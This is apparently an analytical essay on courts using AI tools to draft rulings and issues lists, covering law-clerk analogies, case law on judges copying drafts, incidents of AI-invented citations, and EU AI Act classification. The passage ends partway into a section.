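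The first law clerk in the United States worked for Horace Gray, a Supreme Court justice who paid the clerk personally. Congress began funding clerks for the court in 1886, and by the 1980s they worked throughout the federal courts. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, describes how clerks went from taking dictation to researching the law and then drafting opinions. Ehrlich, a California appellate lawyer, sees a strong argument that AI is the next step.

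The Los Angeles court makes the same comparison. Its chief spokesman, Rob Oftring, said that research attorneys and clerks have long helped judges with summaries, analysis and drafting. He added that such help "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making" (KFI AM 640, *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, 2026).

Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's chief executive and a former clerk at a federal appeals court, argues that courts have little choice but to use AI. In Daily Journal's *Learned Hand founder Shlomo Klapper on AI's role in the judge's chambers* (2026), he says that courts lack resources, backlogs are growing and a wave of AI-generated lawsuits will make matters worse. He told CalMatters that every judge and staff attorney needs an AI clerk because hiring can't keep up with the growth in cases.

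The argument is strongest for judges who have no clerk and who, without a machine's draft, might have only a few hurried minutes with the file. The Los Angeles pilot is a poor test of this because its six judges already have research attorneys.

Supporters can also point to the quality of the work. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a blinded study in which contract law professors compared AI answers to common hypothetical problems with fellow professors' answers, and preferred the AI answers about 75% of the time. They rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's. But the hypothetical problems supplied the facts, so the study didn't test whether AI can find them in the case papers, as a judge's drafter must.

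Klapper doesn't claim that the product is free of bias. The advantage over a human, in Klapper's words, is that "we can test it".

### The case against

Kralik, the retired Los Angeles judge, had both good and bad research attorneys, and he threw some of their work away because he already had two bad briefs from the parties. But a judge can train a research attorney. Kralik's last one learned his views and worked as an extension of his approach, "not that of every other judge".

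Kralik also objects to uniformity. Klapper hopes people will get "the same justice in Richmond, Virginia as you do in Richmond, California", but Kralik thinks a lack of independent thinking is a bigger problem than a lack of conformity. When trial judges answer a new legal question differently, appeal courts have several answers to consider, and the eventual rule is better informed. One of Kralik's examples of original thinking is Learned Hand, the judge the company is named after, who in 1947 used an algebraic formula to decide how much care a barge owner owed.

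Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, fears that a draft could predispose a judge to a result. An anonymous Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that courts would use the tool's tentative decision as a reference point "and then get stuck to that initial analysis".

The experiments on anchoring make this fear reasonable, but it applies to human drafts too. Hochman said that even a clerk's tentative view "greatly influences" a judge who hasn't yet taken a position. On this point, the law-clerk comparison helps critics as much as supporters, because it shows that courts have accepted the risk without showing that the risk is small. Kralik's objections, unlike this one, would give a judge a reason to prefer a clerk.

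### One reading across a whole court

A clerk usually works for one judge. By contrast, Learned Hand's software is used in courts that serve more than 20 million people in ten states, according to *Shlomo Klapper*, a speaker's biography from Stanford Law School. Kralik worries that one misreading of a precedent, or one programming error, could spread through an entire trial court.

If human clerks and a shared tool each overlooked issue 2, whether the price cut was binding, in 10% of 1,000 cases like the roof dispute, each would miss it 100 times. The clerks' mistakes would probably be scattered, so some judges would rule on the point while others ignored it, and that inconsistency might alert an appeal court. The tool's mistakes could all fall on one kind of case, such as those in which roofers wrote their own pleadings. The same kind of litigant would then lose each time, and the rulings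 would look consistent.

A repeated error is also easier to repair. Once somebody finds it, the company can correct the tool for every court, which is faster than retraining a thousand clerks. Consistency matters to the parties too, since two roofers with the same contract and the same text message should get the same answer. Kralik's argument is most persuasive for unsettled questions of law, and much less persuasive for questions such as whether a message on page 12 contains an offer.

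### Knowing the drafter's habits

A judge who has worked with a clerk for six months may know that the clerk is careful with figures but too quick to believe a surveyor. The judge can then check the surveyor's report and trust the arithmetic. A judge can learn a tool's usual strengths and errors in a similar way, and might do so faster by reading more of its drafts. But the company that supplies the tool can change its language model, and what the judge learned from the old one may then be misleading.

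Learned Hand's software can use samples of a judge's writing to shape a draft. That makes it only partly like Kralik's research attorney, who had learned how the judge thought about cases. Matching the judge's style may even make the draft harder to check, because a weak argument could feel familiar.

Ehrlich describes another difference. Sometimes the rules lead to a result that strikes a judge as plainly unjust, and the judge looks again for a lawful way to avoid it. Ehrlich argues that AI can't feel the discomfort that prompts this. A court could instruct a tool to flag harsh results, so the practical loss may be smaller than Ehrlich suggests. But someone would have to think to give that instruction, while a troubled clerk might raise the concern unprompted.

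### Accountability and access

Kralik points out that appeal courts can correct a judge and a state commission can discipline one, but asks how a litigant would find a tool's programmers. The contrast with clerks is weaker than it sounds, because litigants can't normally question a clerk either, and the judge answers for the ruling whether a clerk or a tool wrote the draft.

That responsibility has limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, a federal court upheld a judge's immunity from a lawsuit over the alleged outsourcing. Human and machine drafting differ more in what the court can do about a bad drafter. A judge can reassign a research attorney or explain the mistake in person, but with a tool, the court must either rely on the company to find the cause or stop using the product.

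Kralik complains that parties can use Westlaw and Lexis to check a judge's research but can't use Learned Hand. A clerk's memo is usually secret too, but a party's lawyer can read the same cases as the clerk and guess what a competent clerk would make of them. The tool's instructions and settings may affect the draft in ways that an outsider can't guess. One drawback of opening the tool to everyone is that parties could test their pleadings on it.

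A court can also show the parties the draft without giving them the tool. The Riverside division of California's Court of Appeal sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, a month or two before oral argument. Ehrlich has heard its justices discuss "what the tentative says" as though none of them had written it, and infers that a research attorney probably had. Ehrlich likes the practice because a lawyer can attack a mistake before the opinion becomes final. The practice would work equally well with a machine's draft.

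### Speed

A clerk may need days to write a draft that a tool can produce in minutes. In *Judges On AI*, US District Judge Alan Albright suggests that help with organising materials and preparing opinions could give judges more time for contested issues.

Whether a machine's draft differs from a clerk's depends on what the court does with the time the machine saves. If a clerk produces two drafts a day, a judge has up to four hours of an eight-hour day to review each one. If a tool produces twenty and the court expects the judge to keep up, the judge has 24 minutes for each. Ehrlich warns that the time pressure that leads courts to adopt AI can also prevent the checking that makes it safe. A judge may also start reading the file while waiting for a clerk's memo, but a draft that is ready on the day the papers arrive can easily be the first thing the judge reads.

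### Testing for bias

Klapper is right that a tool is easier to test than a person. A researcher can give the tool the roof case a thousand times, changing only the homeowner's name, and count how often it leaves issue 2 off the list. The same test wouldn't work on a clerk, who would remember the file by the second reading.

*LLMs on Trial* (2026) shows that outsiders can run such tests on a large scale. The researchers built a collection of 177,100 case descriptions covering 65 characteristics, and used it to test whether 16 language models acting as judges gave inconsistent, biased or unevenly inaccurate answers. They found widespread, systematic unfairness. The result doesn't show how biased a tool is when it drafts for a human judge, or whether judges are any fairer.

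The benefit depends on someone running the test on the product and publishing the results. Learned Hand had published none by May 2026 and doesn't appear to have published any since. Its "Deep Verify" feature checks every sentence of a draft order against the cited sources, which is useful but wouldn't detect a pattern of omissions that favoured one side. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) concludes more broadly that AI use in the justice system is outpacing independent evidence about its effects on the people the system serves.

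### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

Courts have used human advisers long enough for researchers to study whether judges follow their advice. The obvious method, counting how often judges and advisers agree, can be badly misleading.

Take 100 cases, of which 80 have a clear answer that any competent lawyer would reach. In the other 20, either side could reasonably win:

| | Agreement in 80 clear cases | Agreement in 20 hard cases | Overall |
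|---|---|---|---|
| The judge ignores the adviser, and they agree half the time in hard cases | 80 | 10 | 90% |
| The judge always follows the adviser in hard cases | 80 | 20 | 100% |

An agreement rate of 90% could therefore occur even if the adviser had no influence on the judge. Agreement can also arise because the judge chose an adviser with similar views, or because the adviser has learned what the judge wants. Kralik's last research attorney may have agreed with the judge very often because the attorney had learned the judge's preferences, in which case the judge influenced the attorney more than the attorney influenced the judge.

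### Advocates General at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has a public version of the law clerk's memo. In some cases, an Advocate General, an independent lawyer who has no vote, recommends a result in open court before the judges deliberate in secret. Most earlier counts found that the judges agreed with the recommendation 86% to 91% of the time, although one former insider thought the conventional figure of 70% was too high.

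Arrebola, Mauricio and Jimenez Portilla (2016), in *An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General*, tried to separate influence from agreement. They studied 285 cases from 1994 to 2014 in which someone asked the court to annul an EU measure. Their statistical model controlled for who brought the case, the subject, the type of measure, the number of judges and the identity of the Advocate General.

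They report that the court was about 67% more likely to annul a measure if the Advocate General recommended it. Their method measures a difference in probability, so this means 67 percentage points. The court annulled measures in 35% of cases overall, so the annulment rates could be, for example, 79% with a recommendation to annul and 12% without one.

The estimate stayed close to 67 points whether or not the model included the other factors. This may only show that those factors are poor measures of how clear the law was, though Arrebola and colleagues find it reassuring. They used the subject and the number of judges as rough signs of difficulty, since important cases usually get a larger panel. If both the Advocate General and the judges could see that a measure was plainly unlawful, the model would still count much of their agreement as the Advocate General's influence.

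The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells suggested comparing these cases with annulment cases that had no Advocate General's opinion. In *Creating reliable econometric models of the CJEU case law*, Arrebola and colleagues replied that the court does without an opinion when a case raises no new point of law, so the comparison would be like testing a cancer treatment by comparing cancer patients with people recovering from colds. The reply is convincing, but it also shows that a case's difficulty matters a great deal and is hard to measure.

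Better evidence of influence comes from differences between advisers. *The elusive influence of the advocate general on the Court of Justice* (Sadl and Sankari, 2017) studied EU citizenship cases and found that the court was more inclined to adopt the reasoning and solution of Advocates General with certain career backgrounds and more seniority. Clear law alone wouldn't explain that difference, unless those Advocates General also got easier cases. Their influence was weaker on the Grand Chamber, one of the court's larger panels. A trial judge who sits alone has no colleagues to challenge a tool's draft.

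### Clerks at the US Supreme Court

Justices may hire clerks who share their politics, which makes it hard to tell whether the clerks influence their votes. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, addressed this by using the fact that justices usually choose clerks a year or two before the clerks start, so a new group reflects the justice's earlier views. They compared changes in the clerks' politics with changes in the justice's votes, assuming that justices don't hire for views they have yet to develop. They measured the clerks' politics from political donations, which more than 70% of the clerks had made.

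| Type of case | Extra conservative votes with a justice's most conservative clerks, compared with the most liberal |
|---|---|
| All cases | About 4% |
| Closely divided | 12% |
| High-profile | 17% |
| Legally significant | 22% |

Bonica and colleagues think the clerks mainly persuaded the justices openly, because the effect wasn't largest in minor cases, where justices paid least attention and slanted summaries should have mattered most. But associate justices can have four clerks each, and Justice Antonin Scalia often hired a liberal one to argue against the others. A trial judge with a stack of motions has to rely on summaries far more, so the small overall effect offers little reassurance about drafting tools. The study also measured only political influence, and a clerk with no political leaning could still change the result of the roof case by overlooking issue 2.

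### One memo for many justices

The closest human equivalent to a shared tool is the Supreme Court's "cert pool". Since 1972, the participating justices have divided petitions asking the court to hear a case among their clerks. One clerk reviews each petition and sends all of those justices a memo with a recommendation, as ABA Journal's *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says* explains.

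The legal scholar David Stras found that clerks and justices agreed on more than 98% of petitions. Agreement that high could occur by chance, because the court rejects the great majority of petitions. If the clerks recommended 1 petition in 100 and the justices separately picked 1 in 100 at random, they would agree about 98% of the time. According to ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In*, Stras also found that the court consistently accepted more cases than the clerk pool recommended, so the justices weren't simply approving the clerks' choices.

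The time of year provides a more useful test. New clerks arrive in the summer and are wary of recommending a case that proves unsuitable. In *Seasonal Affective Disorder*, Blake, Hacker and Hopwood investigated whether this caution explains why the court accepts a smaller share of petitions at its first conference of the term. SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight* reports that the early memos are much less likely to recommend review, and that the clerks grow bolder after feedback from that conference. A petition's chances may therefore depend partly on the clerk's experience. But the justices also face a summer's worth of petitions at that conference, which could make them stricter whatever the memos recommend.

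Other research suggests that the justices don't treat every memo alike. In *The role of law clerks in the U.S. Supreme Court's agenda-setting*, Black and Boyd (2012) accounted for how a justice was initially inclined to vote and found that a clerk's power to change the vote depended on the quality of the petition, the direction of the advice and how close the clerk and the justice were ideologically. *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks*, a later study by Black, Boyd and Bryan of petitions from 1986 to 1993, found that justices were more likely to follow a recommendation that fitted the other information in the memo. They were also more likely to follow advice to accept a case if it came from the chambers of a like-minded justice.

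The justices could make that adjustment because they knew whose clerk had written the memo. A judge who receives a tool's draft can check whether the conclusion fits the rest of the text, but has less information about which way the tool tends to be biased. Published bias tests could supply some of that information.

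## When does a decision copied from someone else's draft stand?

Judges copied other people's drafts long before AI, and losing parties have often appealed because of it. The text in those cases usually came from the winning side's lawyer. Appeal courts in the United States, England and Canada have criticised the practice, sometimes harshly, but have mostly let the decisions stand. They look for evidence that the judge decided the case independently.

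### Anderson v Bessemer City

Phyllis Anderson sued a small American city for sex discrimination after it gave a man the job she wanted. The trial judge issued a memorandum setting out the essential findings in her favour, then told her lawyer to write more detailed findings consistent with it. The city had a chance to respond to the draft and did so at length. The judge's final findings differed considerably from the draft in organisation and content.

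In 1985, the US Supreme Court held that even when a judge adopts a party's proposed findings word for word, they "are those of the court", and an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. That standard protects most findings that the evidence can reasonably support. The ruling rejected a federal appeals court's view that such copying justified closer scrutiny of the evidence than usual. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on judicial copying, reproduces the key passage.

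The Supreme Court still disliked the practice. It had criticised trial courts for adopting winners' drafts verbatim, especially when the drafts were full of conclusions without citing the evidence. It also recognised that lawyers may exaggerate once they know the judge has decided in their favour. But the trial judge in Anderson had supplied the framework, heard the city's objections and changed the draft, so the Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the judge's own.

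In Anderson, the judge reached the main conclusions before the lawyer filled in the detail. AI drafting tools can reverse that order, because a judge who opens a tool's tentative ruling before reading the file gets the framework from the draft. Judge Rodriguez lets AI draft a ruling only after deciding the outcome, which is much closer to what the Supreme Court accepted.

### When American courts have objected

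In *Andre v Bendix Corp.*, another case from 1985, the trial judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's closing brief, including the spelling mistakes. The decision referred to numbered "Facts" that appeared only in a separate document, which the judge had not adopted. The winner pointed to 94 places where the judge had changed the brief, mostly by deleting a few words or sentences. The appeals court took these edits as proof that the judge had read the brief, but it agreed that the losing company was entitled to a new trial because the findings were inadequate.

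Showing that the judge read the findings is a minimal requirement, but a judge can fail to meet it. According to the court in *Andre*, an injunction was overturned on an earlier appeal because the trial judge had not read the findings before issuing them.

Maine's highest court objected for a different reason in *Clifford v Klein* (1983). The trial judge had asked only the winning side for findings and had not explained the decision to that side's lawyer. The evidence was long and conflicting, so the lawyer couldn't have known why the judge had reached that result. The court sent the case back for proper findings.

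A federal appeals court went further in *Bright v Westmoreland County* (2004), where the trial judge had issued a nearly verbatim copy of one side's proposed opinion. The appeals court distinguished findings, which lawyers may propose, from the opinion that explains the decision. It held that an opinion is "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims". On that reasoning, an AI-drafted opinion should worry an appeals court more than an AI-drafted list of facts. But *Bright* concerned a draft by a party's lawyer, and courts have long accepted opinions drafted by law clerks, so a court might well treat its own AI tool like a clerk.

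### Crinion v IG Markets

IG Markets, a trading firm, sued the Crinions, a father and son, over trades that had lost more than €2 million. The judge believed the firm and wrote the judgment by editing a Word file of its lawyer's closing submissions. On appeal, the Crinions showed that 94% of the judgment came from those submissions, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013).

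Lord Justice Underhill called this "thoroughly bad practice" and said he had never before seen a judgment based entirely on one side's submissions in this way. Sir Stephen Sedley added that a reasoned judgment is arguably meant mainly to explain to the losers why they lost, which a copy of the winner's argument doesn't do.

According to New Law Journal's digest *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), the test the Court of Appeal applied allows a judge to make extensive use of a lawyer's submissions, even for the reasoning that decides the case. But the judge must make clear that they have fully considered the opposing arguments and exercised independent judgement.

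The judgment against the Crinions only just survived appeal, because the appeal judges found barely enough of the trial judge's own material to show that he had engaged with the defence. According to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*, the Crinions had complained about the copying rather than the underlying claims, so the appeal did not fully check whether the findings were right.

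### Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital

Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage during his birth in Vancouver in 2001. After a 30-day trial, the judge held the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable for negligence and awarded $4 million. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) gives the origin of the judgment's 368 paragraphs:

| Origin | Paragraphs | Share |
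|---|---|---|
| Copied almost word for word from the family's closing submissions, without acknowledgement | 321 | 87% |
| The judge's own words | 40 | 11% |
| A mixture | 7 | 2% |

British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial by two votes to one, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously overturned that order. The Supreme Court presumes that judges do their job with integrity and impartiality. According to its *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013), the losing party needs strong evidence to rebut that presumption. The evidence must be enough to lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently and impartially.

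Chief Justice McLachlin separates this question from plagiarism in her reasons, which Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) reproduces in part. Nobody expects a judge to write original prose, and acknowledging a source wouldn't show that the judge had thought about the copied material. Copying matters only as possible evidence that the reasons don't reflect the judge's own thinking. Here, the trial judge had rejected some of the family's key arguments and stated the final conclusions in his own words, which was enough to show that he had thought about the case himself.

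The trial judge's reasons also lacked any analysis of causation, the same kind of question as issue 4 in the roof case. The Supreme Court treated this gap as a possible error in the decision, not as a sign of an unfair process. When it reviewed the evidence, it found no proof that the nurse, the hospital or two of the doctors had caused the injury. Only one doctor remained liable, for not properly explaining the risks of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean.

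The test of independence therefore did not remedy the omission of a question that decided the case for four of the five defendants. Those four escaped liability because they also challenged the findings themselves, which the Crinions had not done.

### What counts as evidence of independence

The three courts used different words, but all asked, in effect, whether the record showed that the judge had decided independently. An appeal on this ground can succeed. A commenter on Slaw describes *Sorger v Bank of Nova Scotia*, a 1998 case in which Ontario's Court of Appeal found that the trial judge had copied everything from the lawyers' arguments. Nothing indicated that the judge had tried to consider the case fairly.

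Courts have found it reassuring when a judge announced reasons before asking for a draft, referred to the evidence, edited out a party's bias, or answered the losing side fairly. American courts also consider whether the losing side had ample opportunity to present its arguments, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *The Adoption of Proposed Orders Verbatim*.

Some of these signs are weaker evidence that the judge considered the case if a language model wrote the draft. A lawyer who drafts for the winner tends to leave out the other side's best points, so the judge has to do some work to include them. A model can take only a few seconds to produce references to the evidence, a neutral tone and three paragraphs on why the homeowner's argument fails. The finished ruling might satisfy the Court of Appeal's test in *Crinion* even if the judge had barely read it.

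A tool's draft also lacks a safeguard that helped in *Anderson*, where the city knew about the draft findings and could respond to them. When a court keeps a tool's draft to itself, neither side can object to it. A tool's draft doesn't come from the winning side, though, so much of the older criticism, which was about partisan text, doesn't apply unless the draft reflects one side's version of the case.

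### Shahid v Esaam

Most known cases of AI text in rulings involve invented citations, a cruder problem. In many American state courts, judges routinely sign orders that a party's lawyer has drafted, so a lawyer's mistake can become the court's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) described *Shahid v Esaam* as the first ruling its author had seen in which a court noted that a judge had included an invented citation.

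Nimat Shahid's husband divorced her after publishing a notice of the case instead of having the papers delivered to her. She had moved to Texas, and argued that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused to reopen the divorce, and its order cited two cases that did not exist. Both had appeared in a filing by the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who also seemed to have prepared the order.

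On appeal, Shahid pointed out that the order cited fictitious cases. Lynch's brief didn't address the point, and 11 of the 15 cases it cited were either fictitious or irrelevant. Lynch cited one of them to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the false citations in the order, and could only speculate that AI had produced the brief. It fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum, cancelled the order and required a new hearing.

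The order cited two non-existent authorities, so the court could not meaningfully review the decision and did not need to decide whether the trial judge had thought independently. Shahid therefore had an easier argument than the defendants in *Crinion* or *Cojocaru*, but it worked only because anyone could look up the cases and find that they did not exist.

### What two federal judges told the Senate

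The errors in the rulings of the two federal judges mentioned earlier, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, came from their own staff. In June 2025, Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. A lawyer for the company then pointed out that the opinion misattributed quotations and described court decisions incorrectly, and Neals withdrew it.

In a letter for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Judge Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His office already prohibited this, but only by word of mouth. Neals blamed "human error" for the release of the opinion. He has since put the ban in writing and added levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

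The company caught the errors in Judge Neals's first opinion and got it withdrawn. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reported that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August, again refusing to dismiss the case. The errors may never have affected the outcome, or the first draft may have anchored the judge, but we can't tell which from the two opinions alone.

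Wingate's case is closer to what an issues-list tool does. A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search service, to pull together public information from the case file while drafting a temporary restraining order, which blocks an action temporarily. The court published the order on 20 July 2025 and replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. Across the two judges' rulings, the committee listed misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and fake quotations.

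Wingate (2025) told the Senate that the court had published an early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checks. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cited cases. These copies would expose an invented case, but wouldn't show that a summary of the file had left out an argument.

Judge Wingate's letter also described the mistakes as failures to confirm information, not errors in "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits". He did not say whether he had read the draft before it went out. Under the American cases on copied findings, that could matter more than which software the clerk used.

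These rulings are part of a much larger set of AI errors in litigation. CalMatters reported in May 2026 that the researcher Damien Charlotin had documented hundreds of cases, including nearly 90 from California since August 2024. Most involve lawyers or people representing themselves, and some involve judges.

### LaPaglia v Valve

A dispute over an arbitrator's alleged use of AI came closer to testing the law. LaPaglia, who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve, asked a federal court in California to set aside the award. He argued that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI and so exceeded the powers the parties had given him.

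LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. The award stated that Roblox, a games platform popular with children, had succeeded with horror content, although nobody had presented evidence of this. It also described a Sony–Microsoft partnership and competition from China that, he said, neither side had raised. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, an article from the Silicon Valley arbitration centre SVAMC, LaPaglia also alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

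A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer then asked ChatGPT whether a human or AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had. That answer is very weak evidence, since a chatbot can't reliably identify AI text from awkward phrasing. Valve replied that the answer was the only support for the accusation. Valve also pointed out that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that didn't contain it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) recounts.

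On 9 December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition because the sum in dispute didn't exceed the $75,000 required for that type of case in federal court, so she never decided who was right. Bloomberg Government reported that legal observers had considered it the first case about whether AI-assisted drafting could invalidate an award.

Even if LaPaglia's suspicions were correct, the Roblox statement raises two separate complaints: that the arbitrator used AI, and that the award relied on something neither party had a chance to answer. The second would be a problem even if the arbitrator had read the statement in a magazine. It is also easier to prove, because the parties can compare the award with their own evidence.

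### Why a rewritten draft can pass the test

Tests of independence work best when the judge has copied too many words. An AI tool can influence a decision through its choice of questions, and those can survive a complete rewrite. Two judges might handle the roof case like this:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Reads the tool's draft first, then rewrites every sentence and cuts the repair cost from £6,000 to £3,500 | Works out all five issues from the pleadings, decides them, then signs the tool's write-up unchanged |
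| Text taken from the tool | Almost none | Almost all |
| Apparent signs of independence | New wording and a rejected figure | Very few |
| Who chose the issues? | The tool | The judge |

An appeal court that compared the texts would probably worry more about the second judge, even though that judge did far more of the thinking. It might count the lower repair figure in the first judge's favour, since the judgment in *Cojocaru* stood partly because the judge had rejected some of the family's arguments.

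If the tool had left out issue 2, whether the price cut was binding, the roofer could appeal because the judge hadn't decided a point in the pleadings. A draft that covers every issue but frames one in a way that favours one side is harder to challenge. Suppose the tool merges issues 3 and 4 into "Did the roofer's poor work cause the leak?", and the first judge answers yes, carefully and in their own words. If the evidence could reasonably support either answer, the finding would survive under *Anderson*, and the rewritten text would look independent under *Crinion* and *Cojocaru*.

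If an appeal court had the tool's draft, it could compare structure as well as wording by checking whether the judge had kept the same questions in the same order. But a judge working independently will often identify the same questions that a good list contains, so a match alone would prove little.

### What the losing party would have to prove

A homeowner who suspected that an AI tool had steered the decision would have to show that the adjudicator used one, what it produced, and that the adjudicator adopted that output without independent thought. The homeowner might also have to show that this could have changed the result.

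The Crinions could calculate their 94% because they had the other side's submissions. A tool's draft normally stays inside the court, and under disclosure rules like those in Los Angeles and Riverside, a homeowner might never learn it existed. A party normally can't question a judge about how they reached a decision either.

Without such evidence, a challenge usually fails because of the presumption in the judge's favour. LLRX quotes *Cuyler v Allstate*, a 2007 Georgia case in which the winning insurer's lawyer had drafted the order at the court's request. The challenge failed because the loser had not supplied a transcript of the hearing and had no evidence of impropriety. Shahid had no transcript either, but the two fictitious cases in the order were enough to overcome the same kind of presumption.

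A better tool would leave fewer such clues. If it checks its citations and quotes the file accurately, the losing party has no invented case to show an appeal court, even if the tool's choice of issues changed the result.

LaPaglia tried to get around the problem by citing *Move, Inc. v Citigroup Global Markets* (2016). In that case, a federal appeals court set aside an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel and nobody could tell whether the impostor had influenced the other arbitrators. The difficulty of proving influence was a reason to cancel the award, whereas in the copying cases it protects the decision. But the impostor had a vote, and a court that regarded an AI tool as a kind of clerk would have little reason to extend the rule to it. No court reached this question in LaPaglia's case.

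## What do laws and court rules allow?

Appeals can address a faulty list or draft only after it has influenced a decision, but laws and court policies can set limits in advance. They may let a tool propose issues, findings, both or neither, and they may attach conditions. Most concern the final decision or the text of a judgment, and few mention issues lists.

### Courts in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. In the text reproduced on the website Springlex (2024), these include systems meant to help judicial authorities with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to particular facts. The category also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration.

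A court may use a tool classed as high-risk, but the tool must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk and human oversight.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, cover a tool that helps with either research or applying the law, even if it never recommends a decision. They reject a narrower reading. The wording could be read to require a tool to help with both, and the supplier of an issues list might then claim to be outside the category because the list does not show how the law applies.

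The Commission does not count tools that only organise documents or search for cases by keyword as high-risk. A tool that suggests precedents to fit the facts, or identifies "the relevant legal aspects" and summarises the text, is probably high-risk. Issue 2 in the roof case, whether the price cut bound the roofer, is a legal aspect, so that issue alone could make an issues-list tool high-risk.

A supplier can't avoid the category by requiring a judge to check the output, because the classification depends on the tool's intended purpose. It also depends on who the tool is for. AI for lawyers falls outside the entry because lawyers don't act on the court's behalf. If the roofer's lawyer used AI to write an issues list and the judge adopted it, these duties wouldn't apply to the tool, even though the list would shape the hearing as much as one from the court's own software.

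Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory explanation, allows AI to support judges but not to replace them: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" (*Recital 61*). It also leaves "purely ancillary administrative activities", such as removing names from judgments, out of the high-risk category. An issues list is neither a final decision nor a purely administrative task, so the recital doesn't settle whether using AI to draft one is high-risk.

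### The exemption for preparatory work

Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A tool qualifies if its purpose is one of these:

- performing a narrow procedural task
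- improving the result of work that a human has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment

The supplier makes this judgement itself. A tool cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or behaviour. A tool that rated the homeowner's honesty from past lawsuits would probably lose the exemption.

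The European Commission gives examples for courts. Applied to the roof case, they suggest the following:

| What the tool produces | Probable treatment under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| A transcript of the hearing | Outside the high-risk category |
| A timeline of the work, the rain and the text message, with page references | Outside the high-risk category |
| The label "contract dispute" | Exempt |
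| Facts from the claim, grouped with facts from similar cases | May be exempt if the tool does nothing else |
| The list of five issues | Open to argument |
| Draft findings on the five issues | High-risk |
| Questions of fact that the judge's own draft has not addressed | Exempt |

### Is an issues list preparatory?

A supplier could argue that drawing up an issues list is a preparatory task. The Commission describes preparatory tasks as those that come before the assessment itself, and a court normally needs its issues list before the hearing. The list also contains only questions. The Act's examples of preparatory work include indexing and linking documents. A tool that pairs each assertion in the claim with the reply in the defence similarly puts material in order.

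The supplier could also point to the Commission's example of a tool that extracts relevant facts from claims and groups them by recurring pattern. Choosing the relevant facts takes some judgement, but the Commission thinks this tool could qualify if it does nothing else. *Parekh* also established that, in English employment tribunals, a list recording a discussion is not a ruling.

But under the Act, the possible impact of preparatory work on the later assessment must be very low. Leaving issue 2 off the roof list could change the award by £3,000, and splitting one question in two could change the result of a panel's vote. The Commission also wants the output to be general background, such as references to the relevant legislation, whereas an issues list is always about the case at hand.

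Writing the list also involves a legal judgement, because the tool has to treat the text message as an issue and the roofer's rudeness on the telephone as irrelevant. The Commission says that a related exemption, for narrow procedural tasks, does not cover tools that sort material into "useful" and "less useful" for the person making the assessment. It adds that all the exemptions must be read narrowly.

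The case against the exemption is stronger, at least for a list that states legal questions and assigns the burden of proof. The supplier's best reply is that such a list contains no "specific recommendation or evaluation", the kind of output that the Commission says can't be preparatory. This reply might work for a plain table of each side's admissions and denials in their own words, but it is less convincing once the tool selects which denials matter.

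The Commission's distinction between organising and evaluating is hard to maintain even in its own examples. It puts timelines outside the category because they don't analyse the evidence. But a person or program has to choose which events to include, and a timeline of the roof case that left out Wednesday's storm warning would favour the homeowner.

### The same question after the judge has drafted

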